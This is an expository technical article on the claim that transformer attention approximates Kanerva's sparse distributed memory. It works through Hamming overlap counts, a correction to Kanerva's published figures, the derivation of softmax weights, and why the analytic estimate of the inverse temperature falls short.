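# Transformer attention as an approximation of sparse distributed memory, and where the approximation fails

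## Attention, sparse distributed memory and the claim that links them

Attention carries information between the words of a text inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models. Sparse distributed memory (SDM) is a mathematical model of human long-term memory that Kanerva developed at NASA's Ames Research Center and described in *Sparse distributed memory* (1988). The two come from different fields, almost thirty years apart, but both respond to a query with a blend of stored items, giving more weight to items closer to the query. In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) showed that the two methods give items nearly the same weights, provided that all the vectors have the same length and one free parameter has the right value.

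### Queries, keys and values

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on machine translation. A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies that vector by each of three matrices of learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. The layer uses the key to find an item and passes on the value as its content. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares this arrangement to a book, with keys as the index entries that help a reader locate a subject and values as the text on the pages.

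To update one word, the layer computes the dot product of that word's query with every key the word can attend to, multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding up the results. It multiplies each dot product by a factor β, the inverse temperature, which Vaswani and colleagues set to 1/√n for keys of n dimensions. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

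Take n = 4, so that β = 1/2, a query (1, 1, 1, 1) and three keys.

| Key | Dot product | Dot product × 1/√4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

If the three values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), the output is about (7.55, 3.35), which is mostly the first value with some of the other two mixed in. The third key gets 9 percent of the weight even though its dot product with the query is zero, because an exponential is always positive and softmax therefore gives every item some weight.

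A larger β makes the weights favour the best key more sharply. With β = 1 instead of 1/2, the same three keys get weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Vaswani and colleagues set β to 1/√n to keep the scores from growing with the dimension. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance n, so its typical size is √n, and dividing by √n cancels the growth. They suspected that without this division, large scores would push softmax into a region where its gradients, which training relies on, are extremely small. Each layer of their model ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head used queries and keys of 64 dimensions. Bricken and Pehlevan also use n = 64 as their standard attention setting.

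### Similarity between long vectors

The original SDM uses vectors of 0s and 1s and compares them by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two vectors differ. Attention uses vectors of real numbers and compares them by dot product. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, connects the two measures.

If we write each 0 as −1, every position where two vectors agree adds 1 to their dot product and every position where they differ subtracts 1, so two vectors at Hamming distance d_v have dot product n − 2d_v. Each vector has length √n, so dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity ρ = 1 − 2d_v/n. The keys in the example above, at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the query, have cosines 1, 0.5 and 0.

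The β that Bricken and Pehlevan fit to SDM multiplies cosines, whereas the usual 1/√n in attention multiplies dot products, so the two cannot be compared directly. In the example, every vector has length 2, so a factor of 1/2 on dot products is equivalent to a β of 2 on cosines. For 64-dimensional vectors of length 8, the factor of 1/√n is equivalent to a β of 8.

SDM depends on the fact that nearly every pair of long random vectors is close to orthogonal, meaning that their cosine is close to 0. Two random strings of 1,000 bits differ on average in 500 places, with a standard deviation of about 16, so almost no pair differs in fewer than 450 or more than 550. A copy of a stored string with 200 bits flipped is still only 200 bits from the original, while a typical unrelated string is about 500 bits away, so there is very little danger of confusing the two. Kanerva (2025), in *Autonomous Learning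 with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, works with 10,000 dimensions and gives the endless supply of approximately orthogonal vectors as a major reason for using so many. The effect is considerably weaker at 64 dimensions, where random pairs differ on average in 32 places, with a standard deviation of 4, and their cosines have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.125.

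### The best-match problem

Kanerva built SDM to solve a retrieval problem that Minsky and Papert (1968) had posed in *Linear Separation and Learning*. They divide a memory's work into filing, when the machine takes in a data set, and finding, when it answers queries about it. If a query exactly matches a stored item, finding can be very quick, because the machine can sort the file and use binary search, or use extra memory for a hash table. But when nothing matches exactly and the machine has to return the closest stored item, speed-ups like hash tables stop working, and Minsky and Papert conjectured that the lost speed could not be recovered. Rudolph, Mehrotra and Longobardi (1972), in *Some Results on the Best Match Problem*, described the open question as whether redundant memory could make the search significantly faster than comparing the query with every stored item.

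A memory with a limited number of storage places can return the wrong item if it puts each item only in the place nearest to it and starts each search from the place nearest to the query. *Sparse Distributed Memory Prototype* (Flynn, Kanerva and colleagues, 1988) shows this with a toy example in which addresses are whole numbers and the storage places are at 5.5, 15.5, 25.5 and so on. An item with address 131 goes to place 135.5, and an item with address 161 goes to place 165.5. A query at 150 is closer to 161 than to 131, but a search that widens outward from 150 reaches place 135.5 first, because that place is 14.5 away and the other is 15.5 away. The search returns the wrong item because rounding each item to a single place lost the information needed to tell which item was closer.

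### Writing to and reading from SDM

Kanerva's remedy is to write each item to many places and read from many at once. These places, which Kanerva calls hard locations and Bricken and Pehlevan call neurons, have fixed addresses, drawn at random from the 2ⁿ possible binary vectors in the basic version. The memory is called sparse because the locations occupy only a tiny part of the address space, and distributed because each item is stored across a set of them (Denning, 1986, *A View of Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory*).

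A stored item, or pattern, consists of an address, which determines where it is stored, and a pointer, which is the content to retrieve. Writing puts a copy of the pointer into every neuron within a Hamming radius d of the pattern's address. Each neuron has one counter per pointer bit, which goes up by one for an incoming 1 and down by one for an incoming 0. Later patterns therefore add to the neuron's contents instead of replacing them. Reading sums the counters of all neurons within the reading radius of the query, position by position, and returns a 1 where the total is positive and a 0 where it is negative. The reading radius may differ from the writing radius, but the comparison with attention uses the same d for both.

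A memory with six neurons can illustrate this. Its addresses have six bits, its pointers have four, and its radius is 2. Pattern A has address 111000 and pointer 1010. Pattern B has address 100110 and pointer 0110. After the memory stores both patterns, it receives the query 110000, which is one bit from A's address and three bits from B's.

| Neuron's address | Distance to A | Distance to B | Counters after both writes | Distance to query |
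|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111100 | 1 | 3 | +1 −1 +1 −1 | 2 |
| 101000 | 1 | 3 | +1 −1 +1 −1 | 2 |
| 110010 | 2 | 2 | 0 0 +2 −2 | 1 |
| 100100 | 3 | 1 | −1 +1 +1 −1 | 2 |
| 011001 | 2 | 6 | +1 −1 +1 −1 | 3 |
| 000111 | 6 | 2 | −1 +1 +1 −1 | 5 |

Pattern A is stored in four neurons and pattern B in three, and the neuron at 110010 holds both. For this query, the memory reads the neurons in the first four rows, which together hold three copies of A's pointer and two of B's. Their counters add up to +1, −1, +5 and −5, which the majority rule turns into 1010, the pointer of A. This is the right answer because A is closer to the query, and the memory reaches it without comparing the query with either pattern.

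Two copies against three is a narrow margin, but the margin is much wider in a memory of realistic size. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) describes a sample memory with 1,000-bit addresses, a million neurons, 10,000 stored patterns and a radius of 447. An address activates about 445 neurons on average. Two unrelated addresses share only about 0.2 activated neurons on average, again because long random vectors lie far apart. A query with the exact address of a stored pattern therefore retrieves about 445 copies of the right pointer and about 2,000 stray copies of others. The stray copies are random, so their 1s and 0s tend to cancel, while the copies of the right pointer reinforce one another.

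The successful read does not clearly answer Minsky and Papert. The sample memory has to compare each query with a million neuron addresses, a hundred times as many comparisons as an exhaustive search through its 10,000 patterns. But SDM's comparisons are independent, so suitable hardware can make them all at once, and their number stays fixed however many patterns the memory holds. Flynn and colleagues say that simulating SDM on a conventional computer is extremely slow. The retrieved pattern is also only probably right. Kanerva advises storing no more patterns than 1 to 5 percent of the number of neurons, because with too many patterns the stray copies overwhelm the true ones.

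### Recalling an item and recalling its associate

The result of a read depends on what the pointers contain. In autoassociative use, a pattern's pointer is the same vector as its address, and querying the memory with a damaged version of the pattern returns a cleaner one. In Kanerva's 1992 demonstration, the memory stored nine versions of one 256-bit picture of a circle, each with 20 percent noise and each under its own address. Querying it with a tenth noisy version returned a picture with much less noise. Using that picture as the next query returned a nearly clean one, and further queries with the nearly clean picture returned the same picture.

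In heteroassociative use, the pointer is some other vector. Kanerva stored pictures of the Roman numerals I to VI as a chain, with II under the address I, III under the address II, and so on. A query with III then retrieved IV, and IV retrieved V. A noisy picture could also start the chain, and the noise shrank with each step. Kanerva compares this to hearing a few bars from the middle of a familiar tune and being able to continue from there.

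Attention is heteroassociative in its general form, since a transformer computes keys and values with separate matrices and the two can differ. Bricken and Pehlevan's comparison covers both autoassociative and heteroassociative uses, because the weights depend only on the query and the addresses, not on the pointers.

### The 2021 claim

Trenton Bricken first wrote up the claim as the final assignment for a class that Cengiz Pehlevan taught at Harvard, in Bricken's first semester of graduate school. Bricken conceived the theory and ran the experiments with guidance from Pehlevan, and the finished paper appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Other researchers had already linked attention to modern Hopfield networks, another family of associative memories, and Bricken and Pehlevan cite that result as one of their motivations. Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations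 in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), reproduces the paper as its first chapter, with the claim unchanged.

In the six-neuron example, the read held three copies of A's pointer and two of B's, so before the majority rule the result was an average of the two pointers with weights 3/5 and 2/5. A pattern's weight in a read is thus proportional to the number of neurons within the radius of both the pattern and the query. Bricken and Pehlevan assume that neurons fill the space evenly and replace this number with the overlap, the count of all possible addresses within both radii. In the example, the overlaps are 12 for A and 6 for B, out of 64 possible addresses. That ratio is 2 to 1, whereas the six neurons gave 3 to 2, so when there are few neurons, their random placement can change the weights considerably.

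The overlap shrinks as the distance between pattern and query grows, and for nearby patterns it shrinks almost exponentially. Softmax weights are exponentials as well. Writing I for the overlap, the claim is that for every pattern

exp(βρ) / (sum of exp(βρ) over all patterns) ≈ I / (sum of I over all patterns)

where ρ is the cosine similarity between that pattern's address and the query. With the two sets of weights nearly equal, the two weighted averages of the pointers are nearly equal too.

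Bricken and Pehlevan say attention approximates SDM under two conditions. The first is that attention must scale its vectors to length 1, which the standard transformer does not quite do. It applies LayerNorm, which puts all the vectors on a common scale, but the dot products of queries and keys can still fall outside the range from −1 to 1. The second is that β must fit the SDM in question, because the rate at which overlaps fall off depends on the memory's radius. The usual 1/√n is therefore not necessarily the right value. Even when both conditions hold, the match remains approximate, partly because the overlap is only roughly exponential and partly because SDM's space is binary while attention's is continuous. Bricken and Pehlevan also define a continuous version of SDM, whose overlaps behave in much the same way.

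| SDM | Attention |
|---|---|
| Query | Query |
| Address of a pattern | Key |
| Pointer of a pattern | Value |
| Overlap between the surroundings of pattern and query | Exponential of β times the cosine similarity |
| Division by the sum of all overlaps | Division by the sum of all exponentials |
| Radius d | Inverse temperature β |
| Majority rule | Nothing within attention itself; a linear projection and LayerNorm follow it |
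| Neurons with fixed addresses | No counterpart |

The last row shows the largest difference between the two mechanisms. An attention layer stores every key and value of the current text separately instead of adding patterns together at fixed locations. It compares the query with every key, which is the exhaustive search that SDM was meant to avoid in solving the best-match problem. It also keeps its patterns only while the text is in the context window, whereas Kanerva meant SDM to store patterns for a lifetime. These differences don't contradict the 2021 result, which is about the weights, because different procedures can produce the same weights.

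Gershman and colleagues describe many memory models by one recipe, in which a system measures the similarity of the query to each key and then applies a function that separates strong matches from weak ones. For attention that function is softmax, which gives graded weights, and for SDM it is a threshold, which gives all-or-nothing weights. The threshold fits SDM if the keys are the neurons' addresses, because a neuron is either within the radius of the query or outside it. Bricken and Pehlevan take the patterns' addresses as the keys instead. A pattern's weight is then a count over many neurons, each of them in or out, and the count falls gradually as the pattern moves away from the query, so the threshold does not contradict the claim that attention approximates SDM.

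None of this shows that trained transformers behave like an SDM. Their vectors are far from random, and training sets their inverse temperatures without regard to Kanerva's radius. Bricken gives "a weak yes" to whether GPT-2-style models behave this way, in a web summary also titled *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*.

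## How the overlap of two neighbourhoods sets a memory's weight

An SDM read only adds up counters, without computing a weight at any step. Some patterns still get more weight than others because their pointers are stored in more of the neurons being read.

### From neurons to patterns

The neighbourhood of a point is the set of addresses within the radius d of it. A read produces a double sum: over the neurons in the query's neighbourhood and, within each neuron, over the patterns it holds. The order of addition makes no difference, so we can also go through the sum pattern by pattern. Each pointer then appears once for every neuron that lies in both the pattern's neighbourhood and the query's, which gives

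total = sum over patterns of (number of shared neurons × pointer)

We can check this on the six-neuron memory above. With each 0 written as −1, A's pointer is (1, −1, 1, −1) and B's is (−1, 1, 1, −1). The query shares three neurons with A and two with B. Three times A's pointer plus twice B's is (1, −1, 5, −5), which matches the totals we got by adding the counters neuron by neuron.

Kanerva had the same result in matrix form. Let Y be a table with a row for each stored pattern and a column for each neuron, with a 1 wherever the pattern's address activates the neuron and a 0 elsewhere. Let W hold the pointers, one per row. After all the writes, the memory contains YᵀW. Reading with each stored address gives YYᵀW, where each entry of YYᵀ is the number of neurons that two addresses both activate. These entries are the weights on the pointers, which in Kanerva's words "equal the sizes of the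 overlaps". This requires counters that start at zero and never reach their limits, because a full counter cannot record further additions and the total no longer counts every copy.

The argument works for any rule about which neurons an address activates. *An Alternative Design for a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Jaeckel, 1989) proposed neurons that each check only ten bits of an address. Two addresses share a neuron if both have the required values at its ten bits. A read still returns one copy of a pointer per shared neuron, but the number of shared neurons decreases differently with the distance between addresses. The weights that resemble softmax therefore come from Kanerva's rule of activating neurons within a fixed Hamming radius, not from pooling alone.

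Bricken and Pehlevan describe the two orders of addition as a neuron view and a pattern view of the same read. They divide by the sum of all the weights, which doesn't change the majority vote, because a position still gets a 1 when more than half of the total weight favours it. The two views are exactly equivalent when they count the same neurons. The overlap counts possible addresses instead, so the equivalence then holds only on average.

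### Counting the shared addresses

For a given n and d, the overlap depends only on the distance d_v between the query and the pattern. This is because rearranging the bit positions and swapping 0 and 1 at some of them preserves all Hamming distances, and can turn any pair of vectors at distance d_v into any other such pair. SDM needs the overlap of only two neighbourhoods at a time, but Junnila, Laihonen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Size of the Intersection of q-ary Hamming Balls* that the distances between their centres also determine the size of the region common to three binary neighbourhoods, though not to four or more.

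To count the overlap, we can split the n positions into the n − d_v where query and pattern agree and the d_v where they differ. Consider any possible neuron address. Let z be the number of agreeing positions at which the neuron has the opposite bit from both. At each differing position the neuron must match one of the two, because there are only two possible bits. Let c be the number of these positions at which it matches the pattern, which leaves d_v − c at which it matches the query. Then

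distance from neuron to query = z + c

distance from neuron to pattern = z + d_v − c

The neuron lies in both neighbourhoods if neither distance exceeds d, so z can be at most d minus the larger of c and d_v − c. Writing C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of m, there are C(d_v, c) ways to place the c matches and C(n − d_v, z) ways to place the z mismatches. The overlap is therefore

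I(d_v) = Σ_c C(d_v, c) · Σ_{z ≤ d − max(c, d_v − c)} C(n − d_v, z)

where c runs from 0 to d_v, z starts at 0, and the inner sum is zero if its upper limit is negative.

In the six-bit memory with radius 2, the query is one bit from A and three bits from B. For A, c can be 0 or 1, and in either case z can be 0 or 1. Each value of c therefore gives 1 + 5 = 6 addresses, for a total of 12. For B, c = 0 and c = 3 put the neuron too far from either the pattern or the query. When c is 1 or 2, z must be 0, so each of these values gives three addresses, for a total of 6. The formula's totals match the two overlaps given earlier.

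Bricken and Pehlevan's version of the formula looks different:

I(d_v) = Σ_a Σ_c C(n − d_v, a) · C(d_v, c)

with a running from n − d − ⌊d_v/2⌋ to n − d_v, and c from max(0, n − d − a) to d_v − (n − d − a). The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Their a is the number of agreeing positions at which the neuron matches both vectors, so a = n − d_v − z. With this substitution, the condition z + c ≤ d becomes the upper limit on c, and z + d_v − c ≤ d becomes the lower one. Adding the two conditions gives a ≥ n − d − d_v/2, which is the lower limit on a. The binomial coefficients also agree, because choosing the a positions that match is the same as choosing the z that don't. Both formulas thus count the same addresses and only group them differently.

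The upper limit on c in the second version can exceed d_v, which matters when programming it. The extra terms are zero under the usual convention, stated by Junnila and colleagues, that C(m, k) = 0 when k > m.

Kanerva's 1988 book also gives an exact formula, with a proof that takes several pages. Bricken and Pehlevan took the idea for their shorter derivation from Jaeckel and checked that the two formulas give the same numbers.

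### The overlap in 64 dimensions

The formula gives the overlaps below for 64-bit addresses and a radius of 11, one of the settings that Bricken and Pehlevan compare with attention. The last column shows the average number of neurons that a query and a pattern would share in a memory with 10¹¹ neurons.

| Distance d_v | Cosine ρ | Overlap I(d_v) | Relative to distance 0 | Expected shared neurons, r = 10¹¹ |
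|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.28 × 10¹¹ | 1 | 5,029 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 3.12 × 10¹¹ | 0.336 | 1,691 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ | 0.142 | 713 |
| 10 | 0.688 | 8.95 × 10⁹ | 0.0096 | 49 |
| 20 | 0.375 | 8.65 × 10⁶ | 0.0000093 | 0.05 |
| 22 | 0.313 | 705,432 | 0.00000076 | 0.004 |
| 23 or more | 0.281 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neighbourhood contains 928 billion addresses, about one in 20 million of the 2⁶⁴ possible addresses. A pattern ten bits from the query gets less than 1 percent of the weight of an exact match.

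The table skips odd distances because each gives the same overlap as the next even one, so I(1) equals I(2) and I(21) equals I(22). Suppose a pattern at an odd distance from the query moves one bit further away. The overlap loses the neurons that were exactly d bits from the pattern and agreed with it at the bit that changed. Because the pattern started at an odd distance from the query, every neuron is an odd distance from one of them and an even distance from the other. Each lost neuron was therefore at most d − 1 bits from the query. Flipping the same bit of its address gives a new address that is d bits from the moved pattern and still within d bits of the query. Each lost address has one such replacement, so the overlap stays the same size.

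The overlap therefore falls in steps. A stored pattern loses about two thirds of its weight at the first bit of distance from the query and no more at the second. No smooth exponential can match these steps exactly.

The overlap falls to zero just beyond distance 2d. Bricken and Pehlevan put the cutoff at 2d itself in their main text, but their appendix correctly has zero overlap only beyond 2d. With d = 11, two vectors exactly 22 bits apart still share C(22, 11) = 705,432 addresses, each of which matches each vector at half of the differing positions and agrees with both everywhere else. The error has no practical effect on the weights, since these addresses are less than a millionth of the overlap at distance 0.

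The cutoff matters more for unrelated patterns. Fewer than 1 in 100 pairs of random 64-bit addresses are within 22 bits of each other, so with this radius nearly every unrelated pattern has a weight of exactly zero. The average overlap with a random pattern is about 46,700 addresses, but all of it comes from the few patterns within 22 bits. In Kanerva's 1,000-bit memory, the cutoff is near 900 bits, far beyond the typical distance of 500, so practically every stored pattern has some overlap with the query.

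### The number of neurons

A real memory has neurons at only r of the 2ⁿ possible addresses. If their addresses are random, the expected number of neurons in an overlap is

I(d_v) × r/2ⁿ

The factor r/2ⁿ is the same for every pattern, so it cancels when the read divides each weight by the sum of the weights. Doubling the number of neurons doubles every expected count but leaves the expected proportions unchanged. Bricken and Pehlevan can therefore leave r out of the weights they compare with attention's.

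The cancellation applies to expected counts, but the actual counts are whole numbers that vary with the placement of the neurons. In the six-neuron memory, the expected numbers of shared neurons are 1.125 for A and 0.5625 for B, but the actual numbers are 3 and 2. Kanerva and Jaeckel both treat the counts as approximately Poisson, so their variance equals their mean. The actual count therefore typically differs from the expected count by about 4 percent for a pattern with 713 expected shared neurons, and by about 14 percent for a pattern with 49.

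When a pattern shares fewer than one neuron with the query on average, its individual weight is hardly meaningful. With 10¹¹ neurons, about the number of granule cells that Kanerva's book assumed for the cerebellum, a pattern 20 bits from the query shares 0.05 neurons with it on average. About 19 times out of 20 it shares none and gets no weight. Otherwise it usually shares one, and its weight is about 20 times too large. Either error is harmless if a close pattern contributes thousands of copies, but it can matter if the query has no close pattern.

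A memory with too few neurons has the same problem at every distance. A million neurons are enough for Kanerva's 1,000-bit example, where the larger radius includes several hundred of them. With 64 bits and a radius of 11, the query's neighbourhood would contain an average of only 0.05 of a million neurons, and about 95 percent of reads would find nothing. It would take about 20 million neurons to average one per neighbourhood.

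To make SDM match attention, Bricken and Pehlevan assume a neuron at every possible address, so the number of neurons, r, is 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. They acknowledge that this is biologically implausible. Attention can represent very small fractional weights because it computes with floating-point numbers, whereas SDM needs an enormous number of neurons to represent them as counts. With too few neurons, retrieval in their simulations collapses in some settings.

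They also tested the expected count directly, in 20 simulations with 100-bit addresses, 10,000 neurons and a radius of 35. In each simulation they placed the neurons at random, generated pairs of addresses at set distances and counted the neurons within reach of both. The averages followed the formula, although single counts scatter widely when a typical neighbourhood holds only about 17 neurons.

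### A correction to Kanerva's figures

While checking their formula, Bricken and Pehlevan found slight errors in the overlaps printed in Kanerva's book. Kanerva lists the expected number of shared neurons in a memory with 1,000-bit addresses, a million neurons and a radius of 451, and says the figures come from a continuous approximation of his exact formula. Bricken and Pehlevan computed both the exact values and the approximation, and neither matches the book's figures.

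| Distance | Kanerva's book | Exact | Continuous approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,071.9 | 970.8 |
| 1 | 894 | 958.4 | 888.2 |
| 10 | 743 | 795.9 | 713.1 |
| 50 | 445 | 476.9 | 426.7 |
| 100 | 267 | 285.8 | 254.6 |
| 150 | 162 | 173.6 | 153.9 |
| 200 | 97 | 103.5 | 91.3 |
| 300 | 30 | 32.3 | 28.2 |
| 400 | 7 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

They suspect a rounding error. A radius of 451 takes in a fraction 0.00107 of all addresses, which the book rounds to 0.001, giving 1,000 neurons out of a million instead of 1,072. If we scale the exact values so that the first becomes 1,000, then round to whole numbers, we get all ten of the book's figures, which strongly supports this explanation.

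The book's overlaps are therefore all too small by the same factor, about 7 percent, so their proportions are right. Bricken and Pehlevan call exact overlaps crucial for fitting β, but this error would not have changed the fit, because a common factor cancels from the weights just as r does. The continuous approximation, however, makes the overlap fall too fast with distance, because its shortfall grows from about 7 percent at a distance of 1 to 14 percent at 500.

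Even calculations that depend on the absolute counts barely change. Jaeckel used the book's figures to estimate that the memory can hold 6,433 patterns if a query 100 bits from its target is to recover a given bit with 99 percent probability. The exact overlaps give about 6,380. The difference is small because the correction increases both the copies of the right pointer and the stray copies.

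## From overlap counts to softmax weights

An SDM's weights depend on how many bits separate the query from each pattern, while attention's weights depend on cosines. To connect them, Bricken and Pehlevan convert cosines into Hamming distances and treat the overlap as an exponential function of the distance, from which softmax follows in a few lines of algebra.

### The substitution

For two vectors of length 1 with cosine ρ, the conversion is

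d_v = ⌊(n/2)(1 − ρ)⌋

This is the earlier formula ρ = 1 − 2d_v/n solved for the distance, with rounding down because a Hamming distance has to be a whole number. The exponential approximation is

I(d_v) ≈ c₁ · exp(−c₂ · d_v)

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and the radius but not on d_v. Each extra bit of distance thus multiplies the overlap by the same factor. If we ignore the rounding and put the first formula into the second, we get

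I ≈ c₁ · exp(−c₂n/2) · exp((c₂n/2) · ρ)

Everything before the last exponential is the same for all patterns, so we can call it c₃. Writing β for c₂n/2 leaves I ≈ c₃ · exp(βρ). A read divides each pattern's overlap by the sum of all the overlaps, and c₃ cancels:

I / (sum of I) ≈ exp(βρ) / (sum of exp(βρ))

The right-hand side is softmax. The absolute size of the overlaps disappears along with c₃, and only their rate of decline remains, as β.

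With 64-bit addresses and a radius of 11, a straight line through the logarithms of the exact overlaps at distances 0 to 10 falls by about 0.45 per bit, so β is about 0.45 × 32 = 14.4. We calculated this from the exact overlap formula rather than taking it from Bricken and Pehlevan. Suppose the memory holds four patterns, at distances of 0, 2, 4 and 10 bits from the query.

| Distance | Cosine | Weight from exact overlaps | Softmax weight, β = 14.4 |
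|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.672 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.226 | 0.257 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.095 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.688 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The two sets of weights are close, but softmax gives slightly too little weight to an exact match because it cannot reproduce the sharp drop in overlap as the Hamming distance goes from 0 to 1.

### Converting cosines to Hamming distances

Bricken and Pehlevan assume that some map from binary vectors to vectors of length 1 satisfies the conversion formula "at least approximately". Replacing each 0 with −1 and dividing the vector by √n satisfies it exactly. Attention requires a map in the opposite direction, because its queries and keys are vectors of real numbers, and some sets of real vectors have no binary counterpart.

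For example, take three unit vectors in a plane, with the middle one at 45 degrees to each of the others, so that the outer two are at right angles. With n = 64, the formula gives a distance of 9 bits between the middle vector and each outer one, and 32 bits between the outer two. But two binary vectors that are both 9 bits from a third can differ from each other in at most 18 places.

This problem doesn't affect the weights for a single query, because each weight depends only on the cosine between the query and one key, and we can always find binary patterns at any chosen distances from one query. But a transformer compares many queries with the same keys, and there may be no single binary memory that gives the right weights for all of them.

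In their retrieval experiments, Bricken and Pehlevan converted random real vectors to binary ones by keeping only the sign of each component, and confirmed that all the pairwise distances stayed about the same. This test is easy to pass because nearly all the vectors are close to orthogonal both before and after the conversion. MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, was harder to convert. Setting every nonzero pixel to 1 brought the images closer together on average, so they tested the images only with methods that use continuous vectors.

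The rounding also loses information. With n = 64, each Hamming distance covers a range of cosines about 0.03 wide. The formula converts cosines of 1 and 0.97 to a distance of 0, whereas softmax with β = 14.4 gives the first about 1.5 times the weight of the second. With n = 1,000, the range is 0.002 wide and the rounding hardly matters. Bricken and Pehlevan leave open whether rounding would help retrieval by removing noise or harm it by removing signal.

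### Why the vectors need length 1

A dot product equals the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors, so ordinary attention weights depend on length as well as direction. Suppose a 64-dimensional query has length 8, and two keys of lengths 8 and 12 both have a cosine of 0.5 with it. After the usual division by √64, their scores are 4 and 6, so the longer key gets e² (about 7.4) times the weight of the shorter one. SDM would give them equal weights, because an overlap depends only on distance.

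The length of the query, by contrast, multiplies all the scores by the same number, which leaves the order of the keys unchanged but changes β. Doubling the query's length doubles β, the inverse temperature, as though the SDM had switched to a smaller radius for that query alone. Scaling every query and key to length 1 removes the effects of both query and key length. Any other common length would also work, with a corresponding change in β, but length 1 makes the dot products cosines.

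The standard transformer's LayerNorm doesn't guarantee that queries and keys have equal lengths, because the learned matrices that produce them act after it and can stretch some vectors more than others. Query-key normalization, a later variant of attention, scales the queries and keys themselves.

Attention weights can match SDM's weights whatever the lengths of the value vectors, but those lengths affect how much each value contributes to the output. In SDM, all pointers have the same length once we write each 0 as −1, so a pattern's weight is also its share of the result. In attention, a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a value of length 1. Bricken and Pehlevan found many values with small weights and large lengths in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They also trained two GPT-2 models, one with values scaled to length 1 and one without,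 and the two performed almost identically. Unequal lengths therefore seem to neither help nor hurt a transformer's performance, but because of them, attention can produce a different output from SDM even when the weights are the same.

### Leaving out the majority rule

The substitution matches attention to an SDM read before the majority rule turns the average of the pointers into bits. If one pattern has more than half of the total weight, it wins the vote at every position, and the read returns its pointer exactly. In the example above, the exact match has a weight of 0.672, so SDM returns its pointer alone, while attention returns a blend in which the other three values make up 37 percent.

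Bricken and Pehlevan relate the rule, which rounds each component to one of two values, to the linear projection and LayerNorm that follow attention, but the resemblance is loose. A linear projection cannot round, and LayerNorm rescales a vector without rounding its components.

Because of the majority rule, SDM can also retrieve the same pattern despite small errors in the weights. For example, replacing 0.672 with softmax's 0.632 doesn't change the retrieved pointer, because both are more than one half.

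### Deriving β from the dimension and the radius

So far we have taken the exponential approximation for granted. In an appendix, Bricken and Pehlevan try to derive it from the exact overlap formula, by their own account with "moderate success". Each term of that formula is a product C(n − d_v, a) · C(d_v, c), and they begin by keeping only the largest. A binomial coefficient C(m, k) is largest when k is half of m, so the best choice for c is d_v/2. The best choice for a would be half of n − d_v, but as long as the radius is less than n/2, the lower limit on a is already above that. The largest term therefore has a at its lower limit, and for even distances it is

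C(n − d_v, n − d − d_v/2) · C(d_v, d_v/2)

This term counts the neurons at the edge of both neighbourhoods, exactly d bits from both the query and the pattern. At odd distances, two terms tie for largest, although the appendix counts only one.

The next step replaces each binomial coefficient with a normal curve. For a given m, the coefficients C(m, k) follow a bell shape with mean m/2 and variance m/4. The second coefficient in the largest term is at the peak of its curve. The first is away from its peak by

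(n − d − d_v/2) − (n − d_v)/2 = n/2 − d

The distance d_v has cancelled. This is why a normal curve, whose logarithm is quadratic, can lead to something close to a simple exponential. Moving the pattern further from the query doesn't change how far the coefficient is from its peak. It only makes the curve narrower, because the variance is (n − d_v)/4. Multiplying the two normal curves gives

largest term ≈ 2ⁿ⁺¹ / (π√(d_v(n − d_v))) · exp(−(n − 2d)² / (2(n − d_v)))

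The distance is still in the wrong place, in a denominator inside the exponential. To move it, Bricken and Pehlevan expand 1/(n − d_v) around d_v = 0 as (1/n)(1 + d_v/n + …) and keep only the terms shown. The exponential then becomes

exp(−(n − 2d)²/(2n)) · exp(−((n − 2d)²/(2n²)) · d_v)

Finally, they freeze the factor in front of the exponential at its smallest value, 2ⁿ⁺²/(πn), which it reaches at d_v = n/2. What remains has the required form, with c₂ = (n − 2d)²/(2n²). Multiplying by n/2 gives

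β = (n − 2d)² / (4n)

The formula correctly makes β smaller for a larger radius. But for n = 64 and d = 11 it gives 42²/256, or about 6.9, less than half the 14.4 from the exact overlaps. With β = 6.9, the four patterns in the example would get weights of 0.457, 0.297, 0.193 and 0.053. The exact match no longer has a majority, so under SDM's voting rule the other three patterns could outvote it wherever they all differ from it.

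We can find the source of the shortfall by measuring the average rate of decline after each step of the derivation. The figures below again come from an independent calculation. They start at a distance of 2 because the normal-curve expression is infinite at 0.

| Expression | Average decline from 2 to 10 bits, as a β |
|---|---|
| Exact overlap | 14.2 |
| Largest term only | 14.0 |
| After replacing binomial coefficients with normal curves | 11.4 |
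| After the first-order expansion | 9.8 |
| After freezing the factor in front | 6.9 |

Treating the factor in front of the exponential as a constant causes the largest error. This factor falls by about half between 2 and 10 bits, which is a noticeable part of the overlap's decline, and the last step of the derivation ignores that fall. The derivation also takes the exponential from near d_v = 0 and the factor from d_v = 32, so the two parts describe different distances.

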